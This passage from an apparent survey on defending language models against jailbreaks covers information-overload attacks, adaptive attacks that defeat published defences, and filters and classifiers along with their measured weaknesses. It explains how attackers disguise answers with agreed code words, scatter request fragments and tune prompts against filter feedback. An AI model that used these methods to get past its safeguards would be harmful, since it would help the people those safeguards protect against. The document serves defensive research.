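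The researchers used 1,000 school mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and some harder mathematics problems. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse these subjects, through either a system prompt or extra training, and then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safeguards and reworded mathematics problems to involve crimes. As a control, they also reworded the problems to involve unicorns and magic potions, to check whether strange wording alone caused mistakes.

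The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only answers that got past refusal, so an attack doesn't look worse because it often fails. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, had a tax of about 91%, which leaves an accuracy of 8% or 9%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which adds examples and leaves the question unchanged, barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the tax across attacks reached 26%.

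The attacks themselves caused the loss of accuracy, or tax, since overriding the system prompt or training the refusals away restored nearly all of the original accuracy. The tax was no smaller for larger models. A high success rate didn't predict a low tax, so the two measures are worth combining. An attack with 95% success and a 50% tax yields as many correct answers as one with 47.5% success and no tax.

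Confusing input is likely to lower the quality of a jailbroken model's answers. A rewrite can drop or blur a detail that the answer needs. The model may misread what remains, or decoding the prompt may leave it less capacity for answering. Academic phrasing can also lead the model to discuss the topic only in general terms, which was a common way for InfoFlood to fail. InfoFlood resembles PAIR in that a second model rewrites the request until a judge rates the attack a success, but both studies of answer quality came out before InfoFlood, so neither measured how much quality its answers lose.

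When Fu and colleagues scattered harmless requests through long text, three models still reconstructed nearly all of them, so that form of the attack may reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy measured on school mathematics problems may also be larger than the loss for some harmful requests, because one altered number makes a whole mathematics answer wrong, while a person following instructions might notice a mistake and correct it.

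### Testing a defence

Measuring a defence is harder, because a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Researchers often collect prompts that worked on an undefended model and replay them against the defended one. Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed. Yadav and colleagues tested three defences this way, replaying finished InfoFlood rewrites. A stronger test would have run the whole InfoFlood loop against the defended model, rewriting the prompt after each failure.

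In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn a system's design, and they ask whether the system would still be secure. If a defence against overload shortens long prompts, the attacker should try short, dense ones, and if it paraphrases dense prose, the attacker should try scattered fragments.

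The test also needs a stated budget, which could be a number of queries, hours of skilled work or a sum of money, as in FAR.AI's estimates. Success rates at several budgets are more useful than a single rate, since nearly all defences eventually fail but some take a larger budget to break.

Harmless inputs matter as much as harmful ones when testing a defence, and they should resemble the attack. A defence that blocks all dense academic prose would stop InfoFlood, but it would also block harmless academic questions. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, included 30 harmless prompts built with the same techniques as their malicious ones. For information overload, researchers could rewrite harmless questions with the same procedure as the harmful ones, bury them in the same filler and split them into the same number of pieces.

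When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless inputs can make a defence block far more harmless requests than attacks. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, a defence that blocks 90% of attacks and 1% of everything else will stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Some defences also run the model two or more times for each request, so users wait longer or the company pays for more computers.

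### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how much difference adaptive testing makes. They retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two targeted jailbreaks and the other ten dealt mainly with prompt injection.

They used four kinds of attack, which all repeat the same cycle of proposing a prompt, scoring the result and improving on the best attempts:

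- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. The team used this method on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model gets five attempts per session, sees the target's replies and its own scores, and has its weights updated across 32 sessions.
- Search attacks have a language model write variations on earlier prompts, within a limit of 800 queries.
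- For human attacks, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives results for the search attack on a set of prompt-injection tasks. The defences were applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The static attack was a fixed template, and the number of queries is the median across successful searches.

| Defence | Method | Static attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
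|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| MetaSecAlign | Safety training | 5 | 96 | 37 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |
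| MELON | Second run to compare actions | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |

PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but with it the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description.

The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning beat RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, 100% of the time. These are the two jailbreak defences, so they are the most relevant to information overload. Reinforcement learning also beat StruQ, another form of training, in every test. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key, it made the model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy,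 about the same as with no defence.

Static tests can make a model, as well as a defence, look safer than it is. The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the added defences, but the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, hundreds of people were trying, and the search had only one run at each scenario.

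Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and they acknowledge that they didn't study how hard it was. Their results from human attackers suggest that a defence can make attacks much harder. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.4% when the MELON defence was used. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would still have an 87% chance of at least one success. But that many attempts would give a company many opportunities to notice and close the account, so a defence that an unlimited attacker can beat may still be worth having.

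### What a trustworthy report states

- The exact model and date, with its system prompt, reasoning effort and maximum answer length.
- The source and number of requests, and how often the model answers them when someone asks plainly.
- The judge, the threshold and the judge's error rates on a sample that people have labelled.
- The number of tries, what the attacker learned from each one, and the success rate after one try as well as after all of them.
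- A confidence interval, and the spread of results across versions of the attack.
- The quality of the answers, compared with what the model can do when it isn't refusing.
- For a defence, what the attackers knew, their budget, the effect on harmless inputs of the same form, and the added delay.

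## Can filters around the model catch these inputs?

Filters have two advantages over a model's own refusals. A developer can update a filter without retraining the model. Also, many jailbreaks set a model's training to help against its training to refuse, but a filter only has to score text, not help the user. In the detective novel example, the filter never discusses the book, so a reader can't coax it into finishing a sentence about the ending.

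A filter can catch what the model misses. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10%, only 1% get past both, as long as the two fail independently. Overload attacks make independent failure less likely, because a request too dense or too scattered for the model's safety training may get past the filter for the same reason.

The main argument against filters is that they are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to read every message using little compute. A small filter may not understand a request that a large model can decode. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained filters from five sizes of one Anthropic model and found that the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an extreme case where filters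 that scan only static text miss encrypted instructions that the model later decrypts.

### Five ways to check the input

The most common filter is a moderation classifier. Its developer collects text labelled by type of harm, such as violence or harassment, and trains a model to predict the labels. The classifier gives each new message a score for every type, and the system blocks the message if any score passes a threshold. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) argues that such classifiers cope badly with new attacks because they learn from a fixed set of examples, and that frequent retraining is expensive. A moderation classifier can therefore have the same gaps as a model's safety training. Classifiers also do worse on long text, as the *LongGuard* tests with harmless filler showed.

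A developer can also ask a general-purpose model whether a message is safe. Palit and Woods tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and concluded that it flagged too many harmless prompts to be usable.

Another kind of filter looks for improbable text. A language model reads the message and records how likely it thought each token was, and the filter combines these probabilities into a number called perplexity:

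perplexity = exp(−[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)] / n)

Here n is the number of tokens and P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave token i, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000, as in gibberish. The filter blocks any input whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

A perplexity filter works well against tuned strings of nonsense tokens. It is poorly suited to catching InfoFlood prompts, because a language model writes them in fluent prose, which is fairly probable. Long inputs can also hide gibberish, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. If someone adds 60 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity rises only from 20 to about 20.8.

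SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, tests whether an attack survives small changes. The system makes several copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. It then checks which replies are refusals, takes a majority vote, and returns a reply from the winning side. If each altered copy has an independent chance a of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least three out of five do is

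10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵

The attack wins the vote 16% of the time when a is 30%, and 99% of the time when a is 90%. The vote therefore helps against fragile attacks but can make sturdy ones slightly more reliable. Tuned strings are fragile because changing a few characters often breaks them. Long prose should be sturdier, since a reader can still follow a paragraph with typos in it. The model also has to run once per copy, so five copies take roughly five times as much computation.

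A second model can also rewrite or summarise the input in plain words, and the main model or a filter then reads that version. This targets dense wording, because a good paraphrase turns the question about "concealed agency" back into a question about the murderer. But the second model has to understand the request, and a faithful paraphrase may keep the scholarly framing that made the attack work. Rewriting can also damage harmless requests that depend on exact wording, such as a question about a line of code.

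A summary of a long document may leave out a request buried in it. The omission is harmless if the main model reads only the summary, but it helps the attacker if only the filter reads the summary, because the main model still receives the request in the full document.

The last method is to cut a long input into pieces and check each one. This prevents dilution, because a harmful paragraph makes up most of its piece even if it is a tiny part of the input. But false alarms accumulate. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of 100 pieces with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To prevent this, the developer would need a much higher threshold for flagging each piece, and the filter would then miss more attacks.

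Checking each piece separately is also unreliable for scattered requests, because in nearly half of Fu and colleagues' split requests, no piece showed any sign of danger. A filter has to read the pieces together to work out the full request.

### InfoFlood's filter tests

Yadav and colleagues tested finished InfoFlood prompts against three defences. OpenAI's moderation tool checks for 11 types of harm. Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for qualities such as toxicity and threat. The researchers treated a prompt as safe if all six scores were below 0.5. They ran SmoothLLM with five copies of each prompt and changed 10% of each copy. The table gives InfoFlood's success rates in per cent.

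| Defence | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 86 | 96 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation | 93 | 82 | 94 | 73 |
| Perspective | 96 | 86 | 96 | 75 |
| SmoothLLM | 61 | 56 | 66 | 47 |

OpenAI's tool lowered the attacks' success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, and Perspective didn't lower it. SmoothLLM lowered it by 28 to 35 points, stopping about a third of the attacks that had worked. (The paper prints a drop of 40 points for GPT-4o, but its own figures, 86% and 56%, give 30.) Yadav and colleagues call all three defences ineffective, which is fair for OpenAI's tool and Perspective but not for SmoothLLM.

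Some of SmoothLLM's apparent benefit, though, could come from sending the prompts again rather than from its random character changes. A prompt counted as a success after a single answer with the top score, so if it were sent again with no defence, a slightly worse answer would count as a failure. Sending each finished prompt five more times without changing any characters would show how large this effect is.

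The results for the two moderation tools are also hard to interpret, because the results table has no row for the original, plainly worded requests. Perspective looks for abusive language, and a request for dangerous instructions can be polite. If Perspective would have let the plain requests through too, its failure to catch the overloaded versions doesn't show that information overload had any effect. Yadav and colleagues also don't report how often any of the defences blocked harmless prompts.

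Most importantly, they used the moderation tools to check the prompts, not the answers.

### Checking the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer, so it doesn't have to decode the question, and harmless text in the prompt can't dilute the text it checks. However an attacker words the question, they need an answer they can use. In the detective novel example, the question might be 194 words of literary theory, or a puzzle followed by two hundred pages of timetables. The answer still has to identify the murderer, and a filter given the culprit's name can search for it.

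A filter on the model's answers might work, since InfoFlood's judge recognised the successful answers as harmful. Detection would be harder for a real filter, because the judge compared each answer with a known harmful request. An attacker could also use the filter's verdicts as feedback and keep rewriting the prompt until an answer got through.

The obvious way around an output filter is to disguise the answer too. The reader could ask the model to call the murderer "the lighthouse", so that the answer, checked on its own, would look like a harmless remark about a lighthouse. In their Base64 attack on GPT-4, Wei and colleagues similarly asked for the reply in Base64.

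An output filter also has to be fast. Chat products show an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that checks only the finished answer either acts after the user has seen it or makes the user wait.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to check both requests and answers. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training then writes many requests and answers, some allowed and some not. The developer has these translated, paraphrased, and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which gives the filters examples of harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a rule and generate more examples.

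Sharma and colleagues trained one filter on inputs and another on outputs. They trained the input filter to block harmful requests and also attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a code could get an answer past the output filter. The output filter gives a new score after every token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. During training, its prediction after token t was

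pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the score at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first, the filter learns from each score separately, which makes training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. That matches how the system uses it, because one high score ends the answer for good.

Researchers tested prototype filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful reports mostly reworded questions to seem harmless, or drew out very long answers that the automatic grader scored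 higher because of their length.

On a sample of prompts from the contest, filters cut the success rate from 14% with the model's safety training alone to 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, which is too much for a commercial product.

A later version used smaller filters and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader set of rules from the contest, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of false refusals depends heavily on how many subjects a filter covers.

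Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Among the methods that worked best were ciphers, role play and replacing revealing words with harmless ones. The contest made attacks easier because participants got feedback from a grader on whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

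### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a service receives 1 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The filter raises about 10,000 alarms a day, of which only 95 are right. In general, if p is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the filter catches and w the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

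share of alarms that are right = pc / [pc + (1 − p)w]

When p is tiny, w matters far more than c. Raising c from 95% to 100% would add five correct alarms a day, while halving w would remove 5,000 wrong ones. If each alarm took a person five minutes to check, the company would need over 100 people working eight-hour days. If it blocked every flagged request automatically, many of the people it turned away would probably be chemists, nurses and security researchers, whose questions most resemble the harmful ones.

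Using two filters in sequence helps. Suppose the first filter uses little compute, catches 98 of the 100 attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests, about 50,000. The system sends everything it flags to a more accurate filter instead of blocking it. This second filter catches 97% of the attacks it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. If the two filters' errors are independent, the system still catches 95 attacks but raises only about 500 false alarms. About one alarm in six is now a real attack, and the second filter, which uses more compute, reads only a twentieth of the traffic.

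### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system with this two-stage design after finding that the old one was weak against two kinds of attack. In the first, the scattered form of information overload, attackers hid fragments of a harmful question in, for example, a large piece of software, and the input filter didn't put them together. In the second, the answers were disguised, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the output filter couldn't tell what the words stood for because it couldn't see the question.

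Both kinds of attack make the model's answers worse. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

One solution is an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together as the model writes. It can detect when the user and the model have agreed on a code, such as calling a murderer "the lighthouse". It also has a second chance to catch a request scattered across the input, because the model often has to put the fragments together in its answer.

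This filter caught more but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a filter that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, this first stage is a simple detector that reads the protected model's activations and adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the detector's score with that of an exchange classifier. The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

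| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with activation detector | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

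The gain in security is less certain, because serious jailbreaks were so rare. The old system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the final system had one in 198,000, over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the two systems were equally secure, chance alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in seven. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions and rewards changed over time. Still, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions from the old system, and none did from the final one.

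The size of the drop in false refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old system, which had a rate of 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

### What later testers found

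Skilled attackers can probably do more than the contests showed. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested whole commercial systems, including any filters the companies use, for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 designed by an expert. None passed the 75% mark for a universal jailbreak in any domain on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the expert's did. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's did.

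These results don't show how much of the protection came from the filters and how much from the models' own training. The test may also have missed some universal jailbreaks, because the automatic judges overlooked 23.6% of the successful answers in a human-labelled sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, just short of the cut-off.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the system's replies. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attack of this kind found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop, but running it cost about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

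It also needed 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other. AISI therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each exchange separately. The testers' accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who kept setting off the filter would probably have lost access long before the attack succeeded.

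## Can the model itself be trained to refuse?

The training a model needs depends on why these attacks work. If safety training misses harm in unfamiliar wording, the developer should widen it to cover dense prose, verse, ciphers and long documents. If long or demanding input weakens refusal, training should keep the refusal signal strong across tens of thousands of tokens of other text. If models work out a hidden request but fail to judge whether it is harmful, they need training examples in which no sentence states the harm and the right response is still to refuse.

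Of the three approaches, developers have done the most with wider safety training, which includes training against known attacks and training models to reason about written rules. Researchers have done more to measure the refusal signal than to train models to preserve it. Training on inferred harm is the least documented, although OpenAI reports progress on a similar approach.

### Training against many-shot attacks

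The most direct form of wider training is to train on the attack itself. In Anil and colleagues' tests with many-shot attacks, this raised C, the starting difficulty, but left α about the same. If the floor K in their power law is zero, the number of examples an attacker needs is

n = (C / t)^(1/α)

where t is the negative log-probability the attacker is aiming for. Suppose, as before, that α is 0.5. Tripling C then multiplies the number of examples by nine, which could push the attack beyond what the model can accept. But if the developer later raises the maximum input from 100,000 tokens to 1 million, C has to rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, just to keep the same protection.

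Training on long attacks also takes a lot of compute. One attack of 70,000 tokens contains as much text as 700 requests of 100 tokens each, so a developer has a strong incentive to train on short versions and hope that the model learns to refuse the long ones too. The training may not generalize far, since tuning protected Llama 3.1 8B against long runs of harmful exchanges but not against long runs of harmless ones.

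### Teaching the rules

Developers who train a model against one style of attack at a time have to guess what attackers will try next. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, is meant to teach the model the rules themselves.

The developer writes safety rules in ordinary language and gives a reasoning model a set of requests with the relevant rules. The model reasons about how the rules apply, then answers. A second model, also given the rules, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that were kept, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that is given the rules.

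In the detective novel example, the model would learn to write in its trace that "concealed agency" means the murderer, that a rule forbids naming the murderer, and that it should therefore decline. OpenAI reported that the method made o1 harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o and reduced over-refusal.

The method should help under more than one explanation. By reasoning, the model can translate odd wording into plain terms and judge a request that it had to infer. But it still has to notice that a rule applies. GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, fulfilled few of Fu and colleagues' inferred requests with no surrounding text, but about half at 64,000 tokens. Its safety also depended heavily on reasoning effort, so a user who can lower that effort can remove much of the benefit.

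### SafePATH and STAR-1

Fu and colleagues also tested two public training methods on a much smaller reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. SafePATH trains a model to start its reasoning with a short reminder about safety. STAR-1 uses about 1,000 examples of reasoning that applies written safety policies, so it resembles a small, open version of deliberative alignment. The table gives safety ratios in per cent. The last column is the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

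| Model | Explicit | Two parts | Chain | Deduction | Average of inferred | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 29.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With SafePATH | 100 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Neither tuned model fulfilled any explicit request. When the models had to infer the request, 18% of answers with SafePATH and 45% with STAR-1 were still unsafe.

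That is a large improvement on the original model, which gave unsafe answers to about two thirds of the inferred requests. But the trained model also refuses two in five harmless prompts because they sound dangerous, as the last column shows. It may be refusing scattered requests for the same reason, without combining the pieces to infer the full request.

Fu and colleagues' data could help show whether SafePATH gets the model to judge the combined request or only to react to alarming fragments. Just over half of their split requests had a piece that showed some sign of danger. The model would be reacting to fragments if SafePATH helped mainly with those requests, and judging the combination if it helped equally with the others. Counting how often the model refuses harmless requests split in the same way would provide a second check.

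A 7-billion-parameter model may also be unable to combine the pieces. The original model was safest in the deduction condition, which requires the most inference, and it seems more likely that it failed to make the inference than that it recognized the harm and refused. Some of the tuned models' apparent safety could also come from failed inference.

These results show how well general safety training for reasoning models carries over to inferred harm, but not what training on inferred harm itself would achieve. To find out, a developer would train a model on harmful and harmless requests split in some ways, then test it on requests split in other ways and on longer texts. Such training looks somewhat promising, because GPT-4.1 became much safer when it was merely instructed to consider whether the combined information was harmful.

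### Detectors that read the model's internal state

If the refusal dilution explanation is right, a developer would want to train the model to keep its refusal component high at the end of a long context. Hu and colleagues' defence has a similar aim, but it sharpens attention in a model that has already been trained. Other researchers leave the signal unchanged and build a detector that reads it, which might catch cases in which the model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse.

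In February 2026, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, recorded the activations of eight open models while they read ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. At each layer, the recordings form a three-dimensional block of numbers, X, arranged by prompt, token position and internal feature. A tensor decomposition approximates this block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X ≈ a₁ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₁ + … + a₂₀ ∘ b₂₀ ∘ c₂₀

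Each a lists one weight per prompt, each b one per position, and each c one per feature. The symbol ∘ means multiplying every entry in one list by every entry in the others. Each prompt therefore has 20 weights that summarise how the layer processed it. A simple classifier could use these weights to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in all eight models, even in early layers.

Kadali and Papalexakis then turned the detector into a defence for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. Whenever the detector put the probability of a jailbreak above 70% at some layer, the system skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 ordinary prompts normally. Skipping only the attention part of each layer stopped 61 jailbreaks.

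A jailbreak counted as stopped if the output was harmless, repetitive, incoherent or cut short. The defence may therefore work partly by damaging the model's ability to write, which still denies the attacker an answer but doesn't restore refusal.

Kadali and Papalexakis do not report any tests on long or dense input. Most of their jailbreaks contained instructions to adopt a persona or ignore the model's rules, and the separation in the early layers may simply reflect that unusual style. InfoFlood rewrites contain no such instructions. Kadali and Papalexakis also acknowledge that an attack could escape their method by spreading its influence weakly over many layers, which a long, diffuse prompt might plausibly do.

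A detector from October 2026 uses much less information. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, don't read activations at all. They look at the probabilities that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. Even if "Sorry" isn't the most likely first word, other tokens may become more or less likely after a harmful request. For each token v, they calculate

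Δ(v) = |μₕ(v) − μ_b(v)|

where μₕ(v) is the token's average probability after harmful requests and μ_b(v) its average after harmless ones. They keep the 500 tokens with the largest gaps. The system blocks a new prompt if its probabilities for those tokens are close enough to the ones that known harmful requests produce.

On Llama 3 8B, the detector averaged 96.9% accuracy across ten sets of prompts. The best of three separate guard models, WildGuard, averaged 94.7% and took 553 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 34 for the detector. But the detector's performance varied between models. On Gemma 7B, it let through 41 of 50 prompts from one automated attack. On Mistral 7B, the number of refusals rose from 10 to 82 out of 500 ordinary instructions.

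None of the five attacks in the main tests buried a request in long text or scattered it. The closest to information overload was PAIR, which, like InfoFlood, uses a second model to rewrite the request. The detector's accuracy on PAIR was 78% on Llama 3 8B, its lowest for any set but still higher than WildGuard's 55%.

The detector probably shares the gaps in the model's safety training, because that training seems to create the signal it reads. Its accuracy was 68% on Gemma 7B before instruction tuning and 94% afterwards. If a model never learned to connect dense academic prose with refusal, its first-token probabilities may look harmless even when the prose contains a harmful request. Reading the first token could still help against Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, because the detector would finish before the model wrote thousands of tokens of harmless reasoning about a puzzle, which could otherwise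 dilute the signal. A long prompt could still dilute it.

Companies already use detectors like these. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the protections around GPT-5.6. The activation detector in Anthropic's two-stage filter has had a more relevant test than either academic method, because its attackers could scatter and disguise their requests.

### When honest and malicious users write the same words

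Some intentions leave no sign in the text. Someone who fears that a scammer has targeted their parents might ask for a list of common scam techniques, and a would-be scammer might send exactly the same sentence. If p is the share of users who mean harm and x is the wording of the request, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | x) = p·P(x | malicious) / [p·P(x | malicious) + (1 − p)·P(x | honest)]

If both groups are equally likely to write x, the probability that a sender means harm is still p, the same as before anyone read the message. No classifier, reasoning trace or safety training can improve on that estimate from the message's wording alone.

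The example comes from Xu, Ying and colleagues' *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (November 2026). Their experiments concern requests that look ordinary, which is a weaker condition than being identical to honest ones. They had each of 11 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score incoming requests for likely harm, and used the scores as a filter against eight existing jailbreaks.

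The strangest-looking attacks did badly against the filter. Hiding a request in computer code got unsafe answers 61% of the time when there was no filter, but only 2% of those prompts got past the filter. Requests in the past tense, which look like questions about history, got past it 75% of the time. This is encouraging for the more bizarre kinds of information overload, because a prompt that no honest person would write is easier to detect. Dense academic prose is harder to filter, since plenty of honest people write it.

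Xu, Ying and colleagues then built an attack in which a second model surrounds the request with realistic detail. On 100 harmful requests, one version got unsafe answers 95% of the time, and 96% of its prompts passed the filter. The 95% figure may overstate the danger, because the judge counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse.

The attack may also have been easier to distinguish from harmless prompts than the title suggests. When the researchers gave a filter a description of the attack's typical features, it let through only 4% to 28% of the prompts from that version, depending on the model and the set of requests. Either the attack prompts differed from harmless ones, or the filter was blocking harmless ones as well. The researchers didn't measure false alarms, so it's unclear which.

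Even when two requests are worded identically, a model has options between answering fully and refusing. It could describe the warning signs of a scam without writing the scammer's script. How much it should help is partly a matter of values, and people disagree. Xu, Ying and colleagues asked 95 people about seven ambiguous requests. For a question about gaslighting tactics, 49.5% favoured answering and 12.6% favoured refusing. For a question about how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory, 66.3% favoured refusing. People were least certain about a question on how hackers had broken into a website, with 42.1% neutral or unsure. Developers therefore have no agreed standard for which requests a model should be trained to refuse.

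Information about the user can help when the text of a prompt isn't enough to judge a request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Deciding whom to trust is also hard, but the decision doesn't depend on how someone words a prompt.

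### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a successful jailbreak reveals little. A model can't repeat material it was never trained on, however an attacker disguises the question.

But the model may still work out some of what is missing. A model that is good at programming, for instance, could probably find some ways to attack software without having read about them. In the detective novel example, a good enough reader might deduce the murderer from the earlier chapters even if the developer deleted the final one from the training data. Removal may work better for knowledge that is hard to deduce, such as the details of a particular laboratory procedure.

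This approach is harder to undo than refusal training or filters. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing or run it without filters, but an attacker who wants to put back missing knowledge has to find the material first.

Removing dangerous material from the model is a poor defence against scattered requests, because the fragments already supply much of that material. Removing material about cyberattacks would also make the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, whereas a refusal can in principle depend on who is asking.

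### What the developers report

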